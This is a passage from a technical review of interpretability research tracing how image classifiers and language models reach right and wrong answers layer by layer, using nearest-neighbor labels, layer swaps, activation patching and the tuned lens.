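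In ordinary models, changing any single layer usually removed fewer than 15% of the memorized wrong labels. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, undoing the memorization completely required changing seven to ten layers. Early layers generally mattered most, especially in tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Later layers mattered more in topic classification. Across tasks, the better a model handled new examples, the more its memorization tended to involve later layers. So the idea that earlier layers generalize and later layers memorize fits some tasks better than others. In a 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

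The closest match to a switch in neighbor labels is the crossing, the first layer where mislabeled examples are, on average, closer to their assigned class than to their original class. Their position at each layer is measured along a line between the average representations of the two classes. The mislabeled examples moved toward the assigned class gradually, starting in the first layers.

Dankers and Titov then replaced half of each model with layers trained on the correct labels. Replacing the bottom six layers kept mislabeled examples from reaching the assigned class in every task, including tasks with a late crossing, while replacing the top six did so in only a few. The toy network with unequal layers behaves similarly, because its last two layers add to the score only if the first two have made it positive. These results are for groups of examples, so the wrong label of a single sentence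 could still depend mainly on one layer.

### Shortcuts spread across the network

Researchers can measure the effect of a spurious feature layer by layer in a similar way. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided each of four image networks into six blocks. They trained one copy of each network on clean images and another on skewed images, in which a cue nearly always matched the label. For CIFAR-10, the cue was a handwritten digit blended strongly into one corner. On test images where the digit was random, ResNet-18 misclassified 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training.

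They then built mixed networks, in which some blocks learned from clean images and the others from skewed ones, and calculated encoding and forgetting. Encoding is the share of the extra error from skewed training that disappears when the first blocks are clean and the rest are skewed. Forgetting is the share that appears when the first blocks are skewed and the rest are clean. For example, if errors rise from 5% to 25% after skewed training, and a network with clean early blocks makes 15%, encoding by those blocks is 10 out of 20 points, or 50%. The table shows how much each block of ResNet-18 adds when it joins the blocks before it. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the cue was a link between gender and hair color.

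| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7% | −3.2% | 9.2% | 23.0% | 64.5% | 6.2% |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 80.2% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features and deep layers mostly forget the features of the real task. "Shallow" is a loose term here, because the largest share of encoding in this network came from the fourth block for the digits and the fifth for the faces. Forgetting was more consistent, with the last block accounting for 67% to 88% of it in all 12 combinations of network and data with this cue frequency.

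The word "forgetting" also overstates the result. In the CIFAR-10 row, the first five blocks together account for only 24% of the extra error. Training the last block, a single linear layer, on clean images could therefore avoid about three quarters of that error, even with features from the skewed blocks. The skewed network still had most of the useful features, but its last layer used them poorly.

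*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) reports a similar effect in networks trained on shuffled labels. A simple classifier that read a single layer of such a network was often much more accurate on new images than the network itself. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it more than doubled the network's accuracy in the best case, although it used the same shuffled labels. Several other classifiers, including k-NN, had broadly similar accuracy.

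A block's importance also depends on how the experiment changes it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-18, making only the fifth block clean removed 66% of the extra error, while making only that block skewed caused 5% of it. The shortcut therefore depended heavily on the fifth block, but that block could not produce it alone. The shares of the extra error removed by making single blocks clean add up to 144%, so they can't be treated as separate parts of a total.

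### Visible changes and necessary weights

These results may be compatible because neighbors show where accumulated changes become visible, while interventions show which weights those changes depend on. The text classifiers provide the most direct evidence for this, because replacing their lower layers prevented a crossing that could come much later. It would also explain how a mislabeled image's votes can switch late in a network that can do without any one of its last layers.

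This explanation does not predict which weights will matter, and the answers so far differ between text and images, between networks, and between data sets. Retraining a late layer on clean images also had opposite effects in two of the experiments. It brought back the memorized labels in the networks of Maini and colleagues but removed most of the shortcut's harm in those of Tsoy and Konstantinov. A possible reason is that clean images with random digits contradict the rule that a digit reveals the class, whereas correctly labeled photographs of ships and dogs do not contradict a memorized label on one particular dog.

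The image experiments also lack a direct comparison. Baldock and colleagues measured neighbors and Maini and colleagues replaced layers, but neither study did both. Someone could replace an early layer of an image network and check whether the neighbors still switch at the same late layer.

### Swapping hidden states between images

A more direct test leaves the weights alone and changes the representation. It needs two images that the network classifies differently, such as a dog and a ship:

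1. Run both images and record their representations at every layer.
2. Run the dog again, but at one layer replace part of its representation with the same part from the ship.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record whether the answer becomes "ship".
4. Repeat this at every layer, and find the layers where the swap changes the answer.
5. Compare them with the layer where the ship's neighbors settle on "ship".

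The swap must replace only part of what later layers receive. If it replaces everything, the rest of the network computes from the ship's activations alone and will output "ship" whichever layer is swapped, even the input. In a vision transformer, one can swap only the class token, so later layers can still add information from the dog's patches to it after an early swap. If the swap changed the output only from layer 10 onward, that would suggest that the patches could still override the token before then. If the token's neighbors had settled on "ship" at layer 5, they would have done so well before the token controlled the output.

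No published study seems to have made this comparison with neighbor labels. The closest is Huang and Chang's counting experiment, which used linear probes. By the middle layers of their 12-layer transformer, a probe could predict the number of objects from the class token with about 90% accuracy, but swapping the token changed the network's count only when the swap was made in the final layers. This gap might be smaller with neighbor votes, because probes can recover classes in layers where neighbors are not yet grouped by class.

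Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used the readout to choose the layers at which to swap representations. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with pictures such as one of a blue banana. At each layer, they read the leading answer from the last token, the position from which the model produces its reply. On average, "blue" overtook "yellow" between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. At layers chosen from this analysis, they replaced the representations of some or all tokens with those from a picture of a yellow banana. Replacing every token changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the color in the picture to the usual one. This is only weak evidence about those particular layers, because a complete swap should transfer the answer at any layer. Replacing only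 the last token changed 0% to 1% of the answers, while replacing only the image tokens usually had nearly the same effect as replacing every token. The answer could therefore be read from the last token at layers where it still depended mostly on the image tokens.

There may also be no single layer where control passes from one part to another. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) describes swaps between pairs of images that differ in one region, in models that judge whether content is safe. Swapping the tokens for that region had a substantial effect in early layers, and swapping the final token had a strong effect in later ones. In the layers between, neither swap had much effect, so a researcher who tried only one could place the decision too early or too late. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that swaps between object categories in a video model changed the outcome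 most often in the middle layers, for all ten pairs of categories.

Partial swaps can also create combinations that never occur naturally, such as a ship's class token among a dog's patches. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a small constructed example of a related problem. Adding the average difference between two classes to a representation changed the decision, but only by activating a unit that was inactive for every natural input. Keeping the altered representation within the natural range prevented the change. A changed decision after a swap may therefore show how the network responds to an unusual representation rather than how it normally reaches its answer.

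*Inference Dynamics* (2026) comes close to making the missing comparison for image classifiers. Its experiments use matched images to remove a visual cue at one layer at a time. For each image, this locates a boundary between layers where removing the cue has one effect and layers where it has another. Measuring prediction depth for the same images would show whether neighbor labels tend to settle before, at, or after that boundary.

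## Evidence from language models

A language model continues a text one token at a time, choosing each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Its training text has no class labels, so a researcher can't look up the labels of a question's nearest training examples as they could with an image classifier. To measure neighbor label agreement, the researcher has to choose a set of texts to search, a label for each text, and a token whose representation stands for the whole text, and each choice can change the result.

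The problem is smaller for networks trained to sort texts into classes, because those texts have labels. *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applied Papernot and McDaniel's method to six such tasks. To get one list of numbers per sentence, it used either the network's state after the last word or each unit's highest value over all positions. On film reviews, voting by neighbors was about as accurate as one network's own output (86.6% against 86.7%). *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) used neighbors in BERT and RoBERTa, two families of transformers, after fine-tuning them to classify text. Neither paper's results show how the labels change from layer to layer, because the first pooled the neighbors from all layers and the second used one layer picked in advance. Dankers and Titov's work on memorization also used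 fine-tuned text classifiers.

### Choosing the label and the token

Suppose that a language model answers "C" to a multiple-choice question about biology, and the right answer is "B". In this invented example, someone finds the ten most similar questions at two layers:

| Layer | About biology | Model answered "C" | Right answer is "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Late | 3 | 9 | 1 |

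Between the two layers, agreement falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the label is the subject and rises from 0.3 to 0.9 when the label is the model's answer. When the label is the correct letter, agreement is low at both layers.

Two photographs of dogs often look alike, but two questions with the answer "C" may have nothing else in common. Neighbors in early layers should therefore agree on the letter about as often as expected by chance, for easy and hard questions alike. Many images have a low prediction depth because their neighbors already agree in early layers, an advantage that questions lack.

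The choice of token can matter just as much. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) showed a vision-language model nine photographs from three classes with made-up names, then asked it to name the class of a tenth. The model was right 82.4% of the time. At each layer, they also assigned the tenth photograph to the class with the most similar average representation. This method was about as accurate as the model when they averaged the photograph's own tokens, but little better than guessing when they used the token from which the model predicts the name.

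That token did contain the class, since a projection trained to keep the directions that distinguish classes gave about 90% accuracy at layer 16. The projection had only about ten effective dimensions, while the token has 3,072 numbers. Removing the projection's 15 most important directions lowered the model's accuracy by 12.9 points, compared with 1.9 points for 128 random directions. The model therefore used information that comparisons of the full representations had missed. De Senneville and colleagues compared photographs with class averages, but a search for nearest neighbors could fail in the same way.

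The scale of individual dimensions also affects which examples are neighbors. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that two dimensions account for most of the variation in Pythia 12B from layer 4 onward, so they will largely determine the neighbors unless a researcher rescales them.

### Subjects first, answers later

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compared two labels for each question, its subject and its answer letter. The study used 9,181 four-option questions on 57 subjects from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and recorded each model's representation of the last token of the prompt. The six models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Mistral 7B. Each model answered the questions without examples,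 with up to five solved examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on up to 1,439 questions.

The team grouped the questions at each layer by density peaks, as in the earlier work on ImageNet, and compared the groups with the labels using the adjusted Rand index. This index looks at every pair of questions. Let a be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a label, b the number that share neither, c the number that share only a label, and d the number that share only a cluster. If $n_c$ is the value of a + b expected by chance, then

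$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{a+b-n_c}{a+b+c+d-n_c}$$

The index can be low even when the clusters are fairly uniform. For example, suppose four questions have the answer "A" and four have "B". One cluster contains three A's and one B, and the other contains three B's and one A. Of the 28 pairs of questions, 6 share both a cluster and an answer and 10 share neither, for a total of 16. Chance would give a total of about 14.3. The index is (16 − 14.3)/(28 − 14.3), or about 0.13, although three quarters of the questions in each cluster have the same answer.

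The subject scores below come from the early layers and the answer scores from the second half of each network:

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, question alone | about 0.25 | about 0.25 | below 0.18 |
| Subject, five examples | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Answer, five examples | below 0.05 | 0.35–0.40 | below 0.05 |
| Answer, fine-tuned | about 0.25 | about 0.45 | about 0.20 |

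With five examples in the prompt, more than 80% of the questions came from one subject in 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B. Related subjects, such as medicine and biology, were also close together. Some of this grouping may come from the prompts. MMLU sets aside only five examples per subject, so prompts for questions on the same subject probably began with the same five examples and shared most of their text.

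The number of clusters dropped around the middle of the network. In the fine-tuned models, a few large clusters then formed, each containing mostly one letter. Fine-tuning changed the neighborhoods mainly in the later layers. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral, the overlap between each question's neighbors before and after fine-tuning fell from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17.

Llama 3 8B answered about 65% of MMLU questions correctly both with five examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning, but its representations clustered clearly by answer only after fine-tuning. A model can therefore answer just as well without these clusters. Doimo and colleagues point out that the output layer only needs each question's representation to be on the correct side of a boundary. In the larger Llama 3 70B, examples in the prompt were enough to produce answer clusters.

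It is unclear whether the answer scores refer to the correct letters or the letters the models gave. The main text describes the labels as the test set's answers, while a caption in the appendix describes them as the models' predictions. The difference matters for wrong answers. If the clusters matched a model's own answers perfectly, all letters were equally common and the errors were evenly spread, the index for the correct letters would be

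$$\left(\frac{4p-1}{3}\right)^2$$

where p is the model's accuracy. For the three fine-tuned models, with accuracies of about 65%, 78.5% and 62%, this gives 0.28, 0.51 and 0.24, only slightly above the reported 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20. So if the labels were the correct letters, the clusters may have followed the models' own answers almost completely, including the wrong ones. The team did not report right and wrong answers separately.

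### The tuned lens

Most layer-by-layer work on language models' answers converts each layer's representation into a prediction of the next token, rather than using neighbors. The simplest tool for this, the logit lens, uses the model's own final readout and works poorly in some models. For instance, in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token.

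The tuned lens first adjusts the representation h with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ that researchers train separately for each layer ℓ:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the lens, but not the model, to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Because the training target is the model's output rather than the correct answers, training does little to reward the lens for learning the task itself.

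Prediction depth is easy to adapt to language models by replacing the neighbor vote with the lens's top prediction. Unlike the vote, the lens needs no labeled examples.

### Right and wrong answers settle at similar layers

In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens to test whether models settle on wrong answers later than on correct ones. They studied five Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 11 multiple-choice datasets, some in more than one version. At each layer, they compared the probabilities of the possible answer letters.

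The average probability of the model's final answer rose abruptly at about the same layers whether that answer was right or wrong, but after the rise it was lower for wrong answers. The distributions of prediction depth for right and wrong answers also had similar peaks.

Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. The published table has 85 correlations between error and depth, one for each combination of model and dataset version. Of these, 81 are positive, but 58 are below 0.3, and the highest is 0.484. The paper's text gives somewhat larger shares, 97% positive and 80% below 0.3. If half the answers are wrong and depths follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a correlation of 0.3 means that a random wrong answer settles later than a random right one about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

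Early predictions were also more often correct in image classifiers, so the direction of the result is mostly the same. But using depth to flag likely errors in a language model would miss many errors and flag many right answers. Lucky guesses may be part of the reason. A blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and the depth of a lucky guess would not distinguish it from a wrong one. Lucky guesses are rarer in image classification with ten or a hundred classes.

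The answer format may be another reason. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens on four models, with 100 questions from each of four datasets. They looked for the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improved most. In a Qwen model, it was layer 25 on all four datasets. In a Llama model, it was layer 18 on three and layer 23 on the fourth. Fine-tuning did not move this layer. The improvement was sharper when the options were labeled with letters or ordinary numerals than with roman numerals.

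If a model's answers to most questions settle at nearly the same layer, prediction depth cannot vary much with difficulty. On one dataset, the accuracy of Qwen's top-ranked option jumped from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and then hardly changed. On the same dataset, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 24% to 63% at layer 18 but reached 80% by the final layer, so later layers still changed some answers.

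Default answers can also distort the measured depth of a decision. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers raised the valid options as a group and later layers chose among them. On MMLU, the top option kept switching, with some bias toward "A" in the middle layers. A question whose final answer is "A" could therefore appear to settle early, even if the layers before the choice were only showing a default.

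### Why this does not test neighbor labels

The tuned lens can pick out one useful direction among thousands, while a neighbor search compares whole representations, so their results could differ widely. On MMLU, for example, Llama 3 8B gave single-letter answers that could be decoded with the lens, but with examples in the prompt its representations formed almost no answer clusters. A neighbor search might still have worked. With five examples, one cluster contained about 70% of the questions in the last layers, and questions with the same letter may have been close together inside it.

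The reading method also affects when a label seems to appear. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) studied text classification with eight solved examples in the prompt. A trained linear classifier could separate the true labels in early layers, but the separation lined up with the model's output words only in later layers. The classifier would therefore find the label at an earlier layer than the logit lens would, and a neighbor vote could find it at a third.

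Kim and colleagues also tentatively report that the gap in depth between right and wrong answers grew with a model's competence on a task. They measured competence by Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for chance. On four-option questions, an accuracy of 70% gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.6. Across datasets, higher kappa was associated with a larger gap in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The two larger models showed no significant trend.

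Lucky guesses could produce this pattern without any change in how a model works. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options whenever it can't answer a question. Lucky guesses would then make up half of its right answers at 40% accuracy, but only about 6% at 85% accuracy. If guesses settled a fixed number of layers later than other answers, the measured gap between right and wrong answers would be nearly twice as large at 85% accuracy as at 40%.

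### The closest work on wrong answers

No published study seems to follow individual wrong answers through a language model's layers and record the labels of their k nearest neighbors. Existing work uses clusters, projections or class averages. For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots 784 questions in two dimensions. Right answers, wrong answers and refusals are mixed together at layer 14, but by layer 28 the refusals and a tight group of confident wrong answers have separated from the rest. The refusals all concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the date of the events may explain part of the grouping.

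Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, comes closest. Rana put 2,256 factual questions to four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for facts such as a person's country of citizenship, so the same answers recurred. At each layer, Rana averaged the last-token representations of all questions that received the same answer to get that answer's centroid, then labeled each new question with the answer whose centroid was nearest. To keep a few large dimensions from dominating the distances, Rana kept the 128 directions with the most variation and weighted them roughly equally.

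In Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest centroid matched the model's eventual answer for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. Agreement also jumped within one layer in the other three models, between 62% and 71% of the way through the network. Questions continued to gather around their centroids for about ten more layers, so their positions changed more gradually than their labels.

As with images, the results depended heavily on which label was used as the reference. Near the end of the network, centroids built from the models' answers identified the given answer for 86% to 94% of questions, while centroids built from the true answers identified the true answer for 61% to 75%. A wrongly answered question therefore usually lay near other questions that had received the same answer.

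Rana called an error a near miss if the model chose the right option when given the same question as multiple choice. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's centroid typically ranked first or second in distance for near misses, and fourth to eighth for other errors. In at least one model the median rank was first, so for half or more of its near misses the closest centroid belonged to the right answer, even though the model gave a different one. These cases resemble the ostrich photographs whose neighbors had the right label in earlier layers but which the network then got wrong. The rank cannot be used to warn of an error, because finding it requires knowing the right answer. The model's confidence can be measured without knowing the right answer, but it separated near misses from other errors poorly.

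Rana also tested whether a representation's closeness to a centroid affects the answer. For wrongly answered questions, Rana took the right answer's centroid minus the given answer's centroid and added the result to the representation at one layer. Late in the network, this made the models give the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for random changes of the same size. Before the jump, it worked in at most 1% of cases. The success rate kept rising after the jump, so the nearest centroid often matched the answer at layers where moving the representation did not yet reliably change the answer. Rana suggests, but did not test, that the answer reaches the last token only at the jump and overwrites anything added there earlier.
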